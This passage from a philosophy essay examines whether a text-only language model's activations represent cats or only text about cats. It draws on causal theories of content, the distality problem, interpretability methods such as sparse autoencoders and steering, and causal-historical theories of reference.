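a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that someone can use it to convey. Understanding an expression means working out i from e. The octopus receives only expressions, and Bender and Koller argue that expressions alone do not contain enough evidence to recover the relation.

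At first this doesn't matter, because the islanders mostly exchange small talk. Then one of them invents a coconut catapult, telegraphs detailed instructions for building it and asks for suggestions. The octopus has never seen a coconut, but it may have noticed that "coconut" occurs in the same kinds of messages as "mango", and that the other islander used to answer such messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that reply. The inventor may be satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Later, when a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to say.

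Bender and Koller gave the bear emergency to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Chatbots now respond to such requests with sensible advice, so models have turned out to learn more practical competence from text than the story suggests, though many of these chatbots have also had post-training or learned from images and are not a clean test of text alone. But the intuition does not depend on the octopus failing. Even if it gave excellent advice on catapults, it would never have seen a coconut, and Bender and Koller say it could not pick out what a word refers to from a set of physical objects.

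This test is too strict to be a condition on reference. Most people can think about enriched uranium, though they could not pick it out from a row of metal samples. The octopus might even do better at identifying a coconut, because it has eyes and could probably guess which object it was after enough messages describing it as brown, hairy and the size of a head.

The octopus is also a poor illustration of premise 2, because it is causally connected to coconuts. Coconuts fall on the island, the islander telegraphs about them, and her signals change the octopus. If the island had no coconuts, the signals would have been different. Bender and Koller write that whatever the octopus learned reflects the speakers' intents and the meaning relation. So if the octopus doesn't represent coconuts, the story is a counterexample to the claim that a causal chain is enough for representation, rather than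 evidence that the chain is missing.

Goldstein and Levinstein have no strong judgement about what the octopus can represent. They grant that it carries information about the catapult, because it can reliably predict who will say what about it. That reason fits badly with the story, in which the catapult is new and the octopus falls back on a stock phrase. But carrying information doesn't require skill at prediction. The inventor's messages changed the octopus in ways they would not have if she had invented nothing, which is enough for its state to carry some information about the catapult. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether the octopus has internal states about the catapult that influence its predictions, whether the structure of those states mirrors the catapult, and whether any optimisation process shaped the octopus to keep track of it.

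Goldstein and Levinstein also think the story underestimates what a clever reader can do with text. Scientists learn about things too small to see by asking what would explain what they can see. An octopus with an underwater copy of Wikipedia could likewise ask what sort of world would produce such articles. Bender and Koller say it is hopeless to reconstruct people's intents without some way to form and test hypotheses about them. But predicting the next message is a way to test hypotheses, since a wrong idea about coconuts will sometimes lead to a wrong prediction.

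Goldstein and Levinstein cite an experiment by Shai and colleagues as evidence that models can do something like this. The researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict sequences of symbols from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves at random between states that an observer cannot see, and each state produces symbols with fixed probabilities. Although the transformers received only the symbols, the researchers found activations arranged in the geometric pattern that theory predicts for an ideal observer's probabilities about the hidden states. So training on prediction can lead a model to track a hidden source. However, these sources were artificial and far simpler than the world behind English text.

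### How much information gets through

An invented example lets us measure how much information a causal chain through text can carry. Suppose that many people each write a letter describing the room they are sitting in. Each room has a cat in it with probability 0.1. If there is a cat, the letter mentions one with probability 0.8, since the writer may not notice a cat asleep under the bed. If there is no cat, the letter still mentions one with probability 0.05, perhaps because the writer misses a cat that died. A text-only model then reads each letter. Its cat-related activation fires with probability 0.99 if the letter mentions a cat and 0.01 if it doesn't.

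The activation can fire either because of a mention or by mistake, so

P(fires | cat) = 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.794

P(fires | no cat) = 0.05 × 0.99 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.059.

Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that there was a cat in the room, given that the activation fired:

P(cat | fires) = (0.1 × 0.794) / (0.1 × 0.794 + 0.9 × 0.059) ≈ 0.60.

When the activation fires, the probability that there was a cat in the room rises from 0.10 to about 0.60. Some philosophers hold that a state carries the information that p if it makes p more probable; Goldstein and Levinstein mention Usher (2001) as an example. By that standard, the activation easily carries the information that there was a cat. Dretske requires a probability of 1, and 0.60 falls well short of that.

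False alarms keep the probability below 1. If the writers never mentioned a cat that wasn't there, but the activation still fired by mistake one time in a hundred, the probability would rise to about 0.90. It would reach 1 only if the activation never fired by mistake either. Without false alarms, a firing would make a cat certain even if the writers left out nine cats in ten.

A defender of language models could point out that Dretske's definition assumes certain background conditions. If these include that writers mention only the cats in front of them and that the activation never fires by mistake, then the probability is 1. But these conditions assume a great deal, since a reader often doesn't know whether a writer is truthful or is describing something in front of her.

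The example also shows why a later link in the chain can't carry more information about cats than an earlier one. The cat affects the activation only through the letter. Once someone knows whether the letter mentions a cat, learning whether the activation fired tells her nothing more about the room. The probability of a cat given a mention is 0.64, and the probability given no mention is about 0.02. When the activation fires, there is a 0.93 chance that the letter mentions a cat, so

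P(cat | fires) ≈ 0.93 × 0.64 + 0.07 × 0.02 ≈ 0.60.

This is a weighted average, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two numbers. Even a perfect detector of mentions would reach only 0.64.

The general result is known as the data processing inequality:

I(cat; activation) ≤ I(cat; text).

I stands for mutual information, which measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another, on average. Its unit is the bit, the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Before anyone reads the letter, the uncertainty about whether there is a cat in the room is 0.47 bits. Knowing whether the letter mentions a cat removes 0.21 bits of it, and knowing whether the activation fired removes 0.20.

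In practice, the limit depends on everything in the letter, not only on whether it mentions a cat. "She is asleep on my left arm as I write this" is better evidence than a bare mention, and a model whose activations reflect the whole sentence could do better than 0.64. Training can help a model use the evidence in a letter better, but it can't supply evidence about the room that the letter lacks.

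*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) draws a sceptical conclusion from a similar thought. It argues that human authors did the difficult work of connecting words with things, through perception, action and social practice, and that language models add nothing to this and can only subtract from it by hallucinating (producing plausible falsehoods). For information about the world, the inequality supports the claim that models add nothing. But a link that adds nothing may still pass on most of what it receives, as the activation does in the example. People learn about uranium from newspapers, even though a newspaper can't carry more information about uranium than its sources do. A model also learns from many authors at once, so it may hold information about cats that no single author had.

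### Writing about absent cats

The letters in the example are an unusually favourable case because the writers were describing what was in front of them. People often write about absent things, and Williams uses this fact to object to a reviewer's suggestion that a model's states might correlate with the word "coconut", which might in turn correlate with coconuts near the speaker. He considers the objection a significant hurdle but does not claim to settle the matter.

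The problem could be more serious if the writers are discussing novels instead of describing their rooms. Suppose they mention cats with probability 0.06 if there is one in the room and 0.05 if there isn't. If everything else stays the same, firing raises the probability of a cat in the room from 0.10 to only about 0.115. Firing might even lower that probability for some kinds of text, such as missing-cat notices, which people put up because the cat is not at home.

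One reply is that text may carry less information about whether a cat is present than about what cats are like. The owner of a missing cat might write on a notice that it is ginger, fears dogs and likes tuna. The notice is still informative about cats, even though the cat is absent. The same is true of memories of dead cats and of much fiction, because novelists usually give their cats fur and claws. If cats barked, owners, vets and novelists would have written about barking cats, and the model's weights would be different. The weights can therefore carry information about cats in general even if most of the writers had no cat present when they wrote.

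Unicorns are a good test of this reply. People agree fairly well on what unicorns are like, and a model can learn from text that they have one horn just as it learns that cats have whiskers. Consistent description can't be enough for text to carry information about a kind of animal, or text would carry information about unicorns. Facts about cats influenced what people wrote about them, whereas writing about unicorns goes back to stories and pictures that no unicorn influenced. So the reply depends on a causal chain from the animals to the text, which exists for cats. That chain also passes on people's mistakes, such as the belief that cats always land on their feet, but information can survive some error.

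A more serious limitation of the reply is that the objection is about activations, while the information that cats purr is in the weights, whether or not anyone is talking about cats. Causal theories assign content to a state mainly by what makes it occur, and a cat-related activation occurs when cats come up in a text. With the same prompt and weights, it would occur even if every cat had stopped purring yesterday. What the model has learned about purring affects what happens next, for example by making "purring" a more probable continuation. A theory could count these effects towards the activation's content, but then it would no longer explain content only by a chain that starts with cats.

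Williams's objection applies to the activation itself, so a defender needs an answer that does not rely on general knowledge. One answer is that a word need not accompany the thing it stands for every time it is used, just as the child asked which animals purr could think of cats with none nearby. It is enough if cats cause such thoughts on other occasions. For a text-only model, cats can do this only indirectly, as when someone types that the cat is being sick on her carpet. Such cases may be a small minority of the prompts in which cats come up. That counts against theories based on overall correlation, but Stampe and Fodor do not determine content by counting cases.

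### Cat hair on a sofa

Carrying a lot of information about cats is not enough to represent them. Suppose, again with invented but plausible numbers, that a quarter of the homes in a town have a cat, and that finding cat hair on the sofa raises the probability of a cat from 0.25 to 0.95. The hair is better evidence of a cat than the activation was, and the causal chain behind it is much shorter, because a cat lay on the sofa. But the hair is not about cats in the way that a thought or a picture can be.

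Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that every effect carries information about its cause. If that were enough for representation, footprints, puddles and dents in cars would be representations, and calling something a representation would explain nothing about how minds work. They therefore regard finding causal-informational relations between language models and the world as the easiest part of their argument.

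The hair lacks the capacity for error. If it came off a visitor's coat, someone might wrongly conclude that a cat lives in the home, but the mistake would be theirs. By contrast, a person who takes a fox for a cat is in a state that is itself mistaken. In the example of the letters, about 40 per cent of the activation's firings occur when there is no cat in the room. The probabilities don't determine whether these firings are errors or correct indications of something else, such as a mention of a cat.

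The causal chain also doesn't distinguish cats from everything else the activation carries information about. Cat hair on a sofa is evidence of a cat, but also evidence that nobody has cleaned the sofa recently. Likewise, a cat-related activation is evidence that cats exist, that people write about them and that the computer is on.

Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore require more than a causal-informational relation. Drawing on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, they say a system must also use a state because of the information it carries. Smoke can represent fire for a system only if the system uses it to find out about fires or to guide what it does about them. Hair that nobody notices does not meet this condition, but a model's activations might, because they affect its output. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not think use is enough either, because it does not explain what would make a state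 wrong.

*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) reports a similar gap in accounts on which models inherit reference from human language. These accounts still have to explain what kind of internal organisation lets the inherited reference guide a model's behaviour, and what reference is if it is neither direct acquaintance with a thing nor merely a causal chain of word use.

The second half of premise 2 is therefore false, because cats do cause a text-only model's cat-related activations, through the people who write about them. The objector can still say that cats affect the model only through text, but then has to explain why a connection through text is the wrong kind. The length of the chain is not a good reason, since people's thoughts about uranium depend on long chains too. Those who think the model represents cats can't rely on the causal chain alone either. They have to explain why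 an activation is about cats rather than one of its many other causes, and what would make it a misrepresentation.

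## Whether the states represent cats or text about cats

A critic can accept that cats cause a model's cat-related activations and still deny that the activations are about cats. Suppose a cat is sick on a rug, its owner comes to believe that it is ill, and she types a sentence about it, which a program cuts into tokens:

cat → writer's belief → sentence → tokens → activation

The cat, its owner's belief, her sentence and the tokens are all causes of the activation. If a state is about what causes it, the activation could equally be about any of them. On this harder version of the objection, the model may have many representations, but they are all about text.

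Philosophers call this the distality problem. The cat is a distal (remote) cause of the activation, and the tokens are a proximal (near) cause. The disjunction problem is different because it concerns causes at the same point in the causal chain, such as a cat and a fox at dusk. Roche and Sober examined theories that define content purely by the probabilities connecting a state with its causes. Of the eight basic theories and 240 hybrids they considered, some could handle the disjunction problem and some could handle distality, but none could handle both. Solving one problem might make the other worse. A theorist can exclude foxes by requiring a very close correlation, but a state usually correlates more closely with its near causes than with its remote ones. Roche and Sober discuss three possible responses to their result and think only one has some promise.

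### The cat and the retina

Human vision has the same problem. Light from a cat forms a pattern on the retina, and that pattern leads to the brain state CAT. Stampe's optimal conditions don't remove the pattern, since, as *Causal Theories of Mental Content* points out, it lies between the cat and the brain state even in good light and at close range. Yet hardly anyone concludes that people see only their own retinas.

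Dretske offered an answer in "Misrepresentation". If an animal can recognise cats by sight, smell and sound, then CAT indicates a cat rather than any particular stimulus, because it sometimes occurs without the smell and sometimes without the sight. An animal that learns can also come to associate cats with new stimuli, such as the bell on a collar. This answers the objection that CAT indicates "cat-sight or cat-smell or cat-sound", because the list of stimuli changes over the animal's life, while the stimuli on it are still signs of cats.

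Peter Schulte proposed a related answer in 2018, based on constancy mechanisms. When a cat walks away, its retinal image shrinks, but the cat doesn't seem to, because the visual system corrects for distance. Schulte holds that a perceptual state must come from such a mechanism to represent a distal object. *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* objects that the core of this proposal is a restricted version of Dretske's and that Schulte gives no argument for the restriction. The restriction matters here because a text-only model has no perceptual constancy, but Dretske's broader idea could still apply to it, since many different wordings may lead to the same activation.

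A model's weights stop changing when training ends, so it can't learn new signs of cats the way Dretske's animal does, but a prompt can supply new ones. If someone writes that her cat is named Biscuit and that Biscuit has been asleep all day, self-attention can connect the second "Biscuit" with the cat in the first half of the sentence. The name could then produce a cat-related activation that it would not produce in a recipe. It is unclear whether this is learning in the sense Dretske needs, because he also requires the state to have the function of indicating cats.

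### Why the nearest cause is not the answer

The statistics seem to favour text. As in the example of the letters, someone who knows the text learns nothing more about cats from the activation:

P(cat | text, activation) = P(cat | text).

The activation is also better evidence of the text than of the cat. In that example, when the activation occurred, a mention of a cat was 93 per cent probable and an actual cat 60 per cent probable. A theory that identifies content with the best-correlated cause therefore implies that the activation represents text.

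But the same reasoning would make human vision about the retina, because once the retinal pattern is fully described, the brain's visual state adds little information about the cat. It would then favor the optic nerve over the retina, because the optic nerve is closer to the brain state. In a language model, the immediate cause of an activation in the twentieth layer is the set of activations in the nineteenth, and the tokens are further back. If content is always the nearest cause, then most activations are about other activations. A critic who says that activations are about text has chosen an intermediate cause, and needs a reason for that choice as much as someone who chooses cats.

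Choosing the best-correlated cause also makes error impossible, because an activation pattern correlates perfectly with the set of all inputs that produce it. To allow for mistakes, the critic needs a narrower content, such as "text about cats". For example, `cat` is a command on many computers that prints the contents of a file, so a cat-related activation in response to a programming manual would be an error. But then the disjunction problem returns, because "text about cats, or text that the model confuses with it" correlates better with the activation.

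Adding a condition about how the model uses its states excludes some causes without choosing between these two. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes that a state represents a feature if four conditions hold:

1. it carries information about the feature;
2. the system can exploit that information;
3. doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature;
4. the state plays a part in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

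A map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but it does not represent the ink, because a person who finds her way by the map does nothing related to the ink. Text about cats is harder to rule out as something a language model represents, because when a model completes a sentence about a sick cat, its behaviour has to do with text. Its behaviour arguably has to do with cats as well, especially if the completion is sound advice. Yetman takes no position on whether models represent only features of text or also features of the wider world.

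### Asymmetric dependence in a text-only model

Fodor's theory seems better placed to choose a link, because it compares the causal connections and asks which depend on which. In a text-only model the relevant connections are

(a) cats cause text about cats;

(b) text about cats causes the activation;

(c) cats cause the activation, by way of (a) and (b).

Suppose that connection (a) breaks, perhaps because everyone vows never to write anything prompted by a cat. Cats then no longer affect the model, so (c) breaks too. But (b) survives, because giving the model an old letter about a cat still produces the activation.

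Now suppose (b) breaks, perhaps because someone damages the weights so that the model no longer responds to text about cats. Then (c) breaks too, because cats can affect the model only through text about them. So the connection between cats and the activation depends on the connection between text and the activation, but not the other way round. The dependence is also synchronic, as Fodor requires, since (c) fails at the moment (b) does. By his three conditions, the activation means text about cats.

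*Causal Theories of Mental Content* makes a similar argument about perception. It considers a dog that affects a mental state only through a single visual projection, and concludes that, under asymmetric dependence, the state represents the projection rather than the dog. It calls the single projection an unrealistic assumption, because people can also hear dogs and see them from many angles. The corresponding assumption is true of a text-only model, which receives all its input through one channel, text.

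The training history doesn't help a defender here. The model would not have acquired its cat-related activations if nobody had written about cats, but Fodor's third condition excludes this kind of dependence on the past. Goldstein and Levinstein rely on a causal chain that runs mainly through training, so most of it doesn't count under Fodor's theory.

Hilary Putnam raised doubts about these comparisons in *A Theory of Reference*. Fodor's theory requires that if cats didn't cause people to say "cat", pictures of cats wouldn't either. It also requires it to be false that if pictures didn't cause people to say "cat", cats wouldn't either. Putnam thinks this second statement might be true, because the most likely situation in which pictures don't cause people to say "cat" may be one in which most people have no idea what cats look like, and then cats wouldn't cause them to say it either. He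 allows that Fodor could reply that a few zoologists would still know. More generally, Putnam complains that if someone asked him what would happen if cats didn't cause people to say "cat", he would have to ask what situation she had in mind. If she replied that the word might refer to something else, she would be using the notion of reference that Fodor is trying to explain.

A language model partly avoids this complaint. Researchers can hold its weights fixed, give it a particular text and see what happens, without deciding what any word refers to. They can roughly test whether the activation would still occur if everyone stopped talking and writing about cats, by running the model on old text. So the step that counts against the states representing cats is more secure for a model than for a person.

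Putnam also sets aside, by stipulation, cases in which someone says "cat" because she has seen the letters C-A-T or because someone has asked her to repeat the word. The remaining causes include cats, statues of cats and meows. The same stipulation would exclude every cause of a text-only model's use of "cat".

### Whether texts about cats have anything in common

Fodor denied that, on his theory, thoughts are about their proximal causes. He argued that a cat can affect the senses in endlessly many ways, for example when it is curled up, half hidden by a curtain, or only heard from the next room. The resulting stimuli have nothing in common except their link to cats. A law needs a single property to connect with CAT, and on his view the only one available is being a cat.

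In *Fodor's Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections*, Adams and Aizawa (1997) challenge Fodor's two reasons for rejecting proximal content. *Causal Theories of Mental Content* raises a related difficulty. Suppose many separate laws each connect one look or sound with CAT. If dogs or cats began to look different, any one of these laws could still hold, and if one law failed, the animals could still cause CAT through the others. There is then no single law that all the others depend on, so the theory assigns no content. Similarly, if "The cat purred" and "Le chat ronronnait" each have their own connection with a model's activation, the theory implies that the activation represents neither cats nor text.

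The result of Fodor's test depends on how one groups the inputs. The activation represents text if all text about cats counts as one cause, and nothing if each sentence counts as a separate cause. Under Fodor's defence, the activation would represent cats if the inputs have nothing else in common.

A model's fixed vocabulary makes the number of its possible inputs finite, but they are still open-ended in the sense that nobody could list all the ones about cats. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has about 50,000 tokens, according to Ruyant's *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, so there are 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, possible sequences of only ten tokens. A retina presumably has a finite number of distinguishable states too, and nobody could list all its inputs from cats either, so finiteness does not distinguish the model from the retina.

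A more important difference is that text, unlike retinal patterns, already has a conventional meaning. "My ginger tom is asleep on the boiler" and "Le chat ronronnait" share no words, but both are about a cat. They would still be about a cat if a novelist had invented both, so this shared property is distinct from being caused by cats. Fodor's defence is therefore weaker for text than for vision, because the property that figures in the law could be "being about cats" instead of "being a cat".

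However, "text about cats", unlike "text containing the letters c-a-t", identifies sentences by what they represent rather than by their physical features. A critic who uses this property must therefore assume that sentences can be about cats. This isn't circular, since the meaning belongs to the writers' language and not to the model. But it makes the model's states depend on a connection between words and cats, so it is less obvious why the states should represent only the text and not cats.

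### Evidence from features inside models

The range of inputs that produce a cat-related activation is partly an empirical matter. If only the token "cat" produced it, there would be a strong case that it represents a word. Researchers can look for activations that respond to a subject across many different inputs.

A sparse autoencoder is one tool for finding them. Single numbers in an activation are hard to interpret because each may take part in representing many unrelated things. The autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild an activation x from a large stock of patterns, using only a few at a time:

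x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ.

Here each d is a fixed list of numbers, as long as x, and b is a constant. Each f measures how strongly the corresponding pattern is present, and is zero or positive. There are usually many more patterns than there are numbers in x. In a common version, training minimises

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ),

where x̂ is the rebuilt activation. The first part penalises errors in rebuilding x. The second pushes most of the f values to zero, and λ determines how hard it pushes. Researchers call the resulting patterns features. They then look at the inputs that make a feature strong and give it a name. Unlike a probe, which learns from examples that someone has labelled, the autoencoder receives no labels, so nobody tells it to look for cats.

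According to Goldstein and Levinstein, Templeton and colleagues (2024) and others applied this method to large models and found thousands of interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Some features were for individual entities such as specific people or places, some for errors in code, and some for deceptive behaviour. These features responded to text in different languages and to images. Goldstein and Levinstein do not mention a feature for cats, so extending the finding to cats is an inference from the other cases.

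If there is such a feature for cats, it is not about the word "cat", because a photograph of a cat contains no words. It could still be about depictions of cats in general, in words or pictures, because a photograph is also a depiction. Claude 3 Sonnet takes both images and text as input, so its features are only indirect evidence about what a text-only model would develop.

Evidence about different languages bears more directly on whether the states represent text. Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who found the shared features for English, French and Chinese, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku by circuit tracing. This method represents the model's computation as a graph whose points are features and whose links show how much one feature contributed to another. Researchers can follow the links back from an answer to see which intermediate steps produced it. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, Lindsey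 and colleagues also found that when the model writes poetry, features for possible rhyming words become active before it writes the line that ends in the rhyme.

Together, the two findings suggest that the model distinguishes words from what they have in common across languages. To plan a rhyme, a model has to keep track of how particular words sound, so some of its features are presumably about words. A feature that is equally strong for "cat" and "chat" is little use for rhyming in either language, since "cat" rhymes with "hat" but "chat" doesn't rhyme with "chapeau". A critic who says that all the model's states are about text has to describe this as a distinction between two ways of classifying text. That is possible, but it makes the text answer less simple than it looked.

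Work from 2026 has done more to extend the methods for interpreting models than to settle whether their states represent cats or text about cats. Goldstein and Levinstein describe activation oracles, which Karvonen and colleagues (2026) developed by training language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. Oracles generalise well beyond their training examples and can reveal undesirable behaviour that later training has introduced into a model. But an oracle that answers "cats" when asked what an activation is about would probably give that answer whether the activation represented cats or text about them. Labelling features raises the same problem, since a researcher who reads a hundred passages that strongly activate a feature may label it "cats" when "talk of cats" would fit the passages equally well. Yetman repeats a warning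 that machine-learning researchers use "feature" sometimes for the vehicle and sometimes for its content, which makes the problem easy to overlook.

### What steering a feature can show

Researchers can also strengthen or weaken a feature while a model is running, which they call steering. If strengthening a feature makes the model bring up cats in a letter about car insurance, then the feature affects what the model writes and does not merely accompany talk of cats. Such a result supports the third and fourth of Yetman's conditions.

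Steering a model by strengthening a feature doesn't show whether the feature represents cats or text about cats, because both hypotheses predict the same result. If the feature represents cats, strengthening it should make the model write as if cats were relevant. If it represents text about cats, strengthening it should make such text more probable. Goldstein and Levinstein give an example of steering with a linguistic property. After the words "I ate these", a model should give "apples" a higher probability than "apple". If a researcher changes the candidate representation of "these" from plural to singular and "apple" becomes more likely, that is evidence that the model uses the representation. Being plural is a property of the word "these", so a successful intervention is compatible with a representation that is about words.

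*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) studies the transfer of activation states between four fairly small open-weight models, including Qwen2-0.5B and Mistral-7B. When defining the scope of its causal claim, it explicitly separates the vehicle from its content, because a system can be internally consistent without its states being connected to anything outside it. If a cat-related pattern had the same effect in a second model, that would show that the vehicle can move between models, but not what the pattern is about.

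Better evidence would come from cases in which common patterns in text don't match the facts. Williams suggests comparing countries and their capitals, because some countries probably appear more often in text with a city that isn't the capital, as Australia does with Sydney. Researchers could adjust a model's activations to fit either the actual capitals or the word statistics more closely, and see which change improves performance more. For a model with only pre-training, good performance means predicting likely text, even if that text is wrong. If a closer fit with the actual capitals still helped more, that would suggest that the model uses information about countries to predict words. Researchers could run the same test for cats using popular mistakes, such as the idea that milk is good for them.

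### Cats, text or no determinate fact

Ruyant defends a version of the text answer, but for the whole model rather than its activations. He treats a language model like a city map or a scientific model, as something people use to learn about something else. He concludes that it represents a class of appropriate linguistic productions, which its makers construct by choosing and filtering the training data and by fine-tuning. For example, they remove duplicate paragraphs and texts with blacklisted words, so the class isn't just everything people write.

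Even if Ruyant is right about the model as a whole, its parts might represent cats. A scholar who wants to predict what a medieval author would have written about cats is trying to represent a class of texts, but some of her thoughts will be about cats. A model could likewise represent cats to produce suitable sentences about them.

If near causes were enough to make a model's states about sentences, as the text answer assumes, then the newspaper reader who worries about enriched uranium would be thinking about sentences in newspapers rather than uranium. The critic can point to other differences between her and the model, such as that she belongs to a community that uses the word "uranium", but then the near cause no longer determines what a state is about.

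There may be no fact about whether a language model's states represent cats or text about cats. A person treats cats and talk of cats differently, for example by putting down food only for cats, and these differences help show which of them her state is about. A text-only model only receives and produces text, so it may not need to distinguish the two, and its activations might then be indeterminate between them. However, a model can correctly output both that the word "cat" has three letters and that a cat has four legs. To get both right, it has to process information about the word differently from information about the animal in some way, even if it produces only text. It would be useful to know whether the two sentences involve different features.

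Goldstein and Levinstein mention a more general indeterminacy without pursuing it. Language models may be so unlike existing minds that there is no determinate fact about how concepts such as representation apply to them. In that case philosophers might do better to revise the concepts. Such indeterminacy wouldn't favour text over cats, because the claim that a model represents text uses the same concept.

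Of the three answers, "no determinate fact" fits best with causal theories taken on their own, because none of them gives a good reason to choose either cats or text as what the states represent. But the theories have much the same trouble deciding whether human visual states represent cats or patterns on the retina, and most people are confident that the answer there is cats. That confidence comes from other considerations, such as what vision is for and what people do with it. Any similar reason to say that a model's states represent cats would also have to come from outside the causal chain.

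Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the further possibility that a model's states have definite contents that match no human concept. They point out that models have "alien" training histories and conditions of success, and so might track features of the world that matter for prediction but have no names in human language. A cat-related feature could respond to domestic cats, litter trays and complaints about scratched sofas, but hardly at all to lions or to cats in veterinary textbooks. Neither "cat" nor "text about cats" would describe it well. The features shared across English, French and Chinese suggest that models often group things roughly as people do, perhaps because they learn from human writing. Still, researchers name a feature mostly by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly, where a human concept is likely to fit best. They would learn more about any mismatch from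 weak and borderline cases, such as lions, toy cats and people named Cat.

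## Whether models inherit reference from the people who wrote the text

The word "cat" refers to cats, not to sentences about cats. The people who wrote a model's training text used it that way, and a model that learned the word from them may have inherited its reference. If so, there would be a reason to say that the model represents cats rather than text, regardless of which cause is nearest or best correlated.

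This proposal draws on a different kind of causal theory, the causal-historical theory of reference. It assumes that people can already think and talk about things, and explains how someone can refer to a thing with a word she learned from others. Its defenders can therefore appeal to speakers' intentions, which Fodor and Dretske cannot do. The theory is also about words rather than activations, so even if "cat" refers to cats when a model prints it, someone has to show separately that a state inside the model does too.

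### How a word keeps its referent

Kripke set out the theory in *Naming and Necessity* (1980). Someone first names a thing, either in its presence or by describing it, and the name then spreads from speaker to speaker. In Kripke's example, parents name their baby Richard Feynman and mention him to friends, the friends mention him to others, and eventually a man hears the name in a market. The man knows only that Feynman is a famous physicist. He would have trouble telling Feynman from Murray Gell-Mann, another physicist, and has forgotten who told him about Feynman, but he can still refer to Feynman by using the name.

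Kripke adds the condition that someone who learns a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person he learned it from. Someone who hears of Napoleon and names his pet aardvark "Napoleon" has no such intention, so he isn't referring to the emperor when he calls the aardvark. A reference-preserving chain is a sequence of speakers who each take over a word from earlier ones and so keep its referent.

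Putnam applied similar ideas to words for kinds of thing. Many people know that elms and beeches are trees but can't tell them apart. If someone like this points at an elm and says "This is a beech", she has said something false, so her word "beech" refers to beeches even though she knows nothing that distinguishes them from elms. She relies on people who can identify the trees, which Putnam called the division of linguistic labour. He also imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that its lakes contain a different substance, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, people on both have the same beliefs about what they call "water". But the word refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those are the liquids that people on each planet have been talking about.

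Gareth Evans objected in 1973 that a name's referent can change even when every speaker intends to preserve it. "Madagascar" was once a name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood sailors and applied the name to the island, and others followed him. Polo intended to use the name as the sailors did, so by Kripke's condition it should still refer to that part of the mainland. Evans proposed instead that a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information that speakers associate with it. For "Madagascar", that source is now the island.

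### Luke and Peano

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen 2024) applies this tradition to language models. In its main example, Luke, who is taking a logic class, has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano until he reads a one-sentence article: "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." The sentence is false, because Kurt Gödel proved this. Luke then texts the same claim to a friend. His message is also false, and it could hardly be false unless "Peano" referred to Peano, since the same claim about Gödel would be true.

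Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano, although his only substantial belief about Peano is false.
2. So a word can refer to something even if the person using it has no experience of the thing, no true beliefs of any substance about it and no ability to recognise it.
3. What makes Luke's message different from ants that happen to trace the same sentence in the sand is that his use of the name goes back, through other people's uses, to Peano.
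4. A model's training text consists of words with histories of this kind.
5. If a model belongs to the community that uses these words, its own use of "Peano" goes back to Peano in the right way.
6. Models appear to belong to that community, because they use language in fairly ordinary ways.

If this is right, then when a model that has read Luke's article prints "Peano", the word refers to Peano as successfully as it does when Luke uses it. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether the model itself refers to anything in the way a speaker does.

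The premises about Luke are hard to reject. He could lack even one true belief that identifies Peano. His belief that people called Peano "Peano" in his lifetime would be false if Peano had a different name then and got his present one later. Premise 6 is much weaker, and Mandelkern and Linzen offer it only as initial evidence. They consider whether belonging to a community requires drawing the usual inferences from a word, such as that an elm is a tree. Text-only models should be good at this, because such inferences connect words with other words. They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and learns to write messages on a screen that responds to his brainwaves. Most people would agree that Izzy's "Peano" refers to Peano. But Izzy can also write "Get me out of here!" and mean it, so he may meet conditions that a language model doesn't.

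### Whether a word's history is enough

In *Language Models and Externalism*, a reply published in 2025, Ostertag argues that a word's history does not generally explain why it refers to one thing and not another. History explains why "water" refers to H₂O and not to XYZ, because H₂O was in the lakes and XYZ wasn't. But it doesn't explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen, because wherever there was H₂O there was also oxygen. Similarly, every cat in the history of the word "cat" was also a mammal, so history alone doesn't explain why the word doesn't mean *mammal*.

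One possible repair is to say that "water" refers to H₂O because chemists, at least in scientific contexts, reserve the word for pure samples, and other people defer to chemists. Ostertag answers that chemists' use varies too. A chemist who asks for more warm water to heat a flask will accept ordinary water, but she may need something more specific for an experiment that is sensitive to isotopes. Other people would have to defer to exactly the right uses, and the history of the word doesn't determine which those are.

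This is a good objection to history as a complete theory of reference, but a weaker one to the claim that models inherit reference. Whoever first used "cat" for a kind of animal presumably had habits of classification that excluded cows. Later speakers don't have to make that distinction again, just as Luke doesn't have to decide whether "Peano" refers to a man or to the man's beard. A model could likewise inherit a word whose referent people had already settled.

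Ostertag also doubts that a model inherits the word's referent so easily. Kripke required the learner to intend to keep the referent, and training on text with the right history doesn't guarantee that a model has this intention. Ostertag accepts that nothing in principle prevents a model's output from referring if models can have such intentions, or if reference doesn't depend on deferring to others, but he is doubtful about both conditions.

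Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reject the externalist picture more thoroughly. They are internalists, who explain meaning by what goes on in speakers' minds. They think a word is something like an instruction to the brain's systems for thinking and planning. Luke's message seems to be about Peano because it triggers the right processes in whoever reads it, and the ants' trail could trigger the same ones. Following the philosopher P. F. Strawson, they hold that people, rather than words, refer to things. Since language models have no communicative intentions, neither the models nor their words refer.

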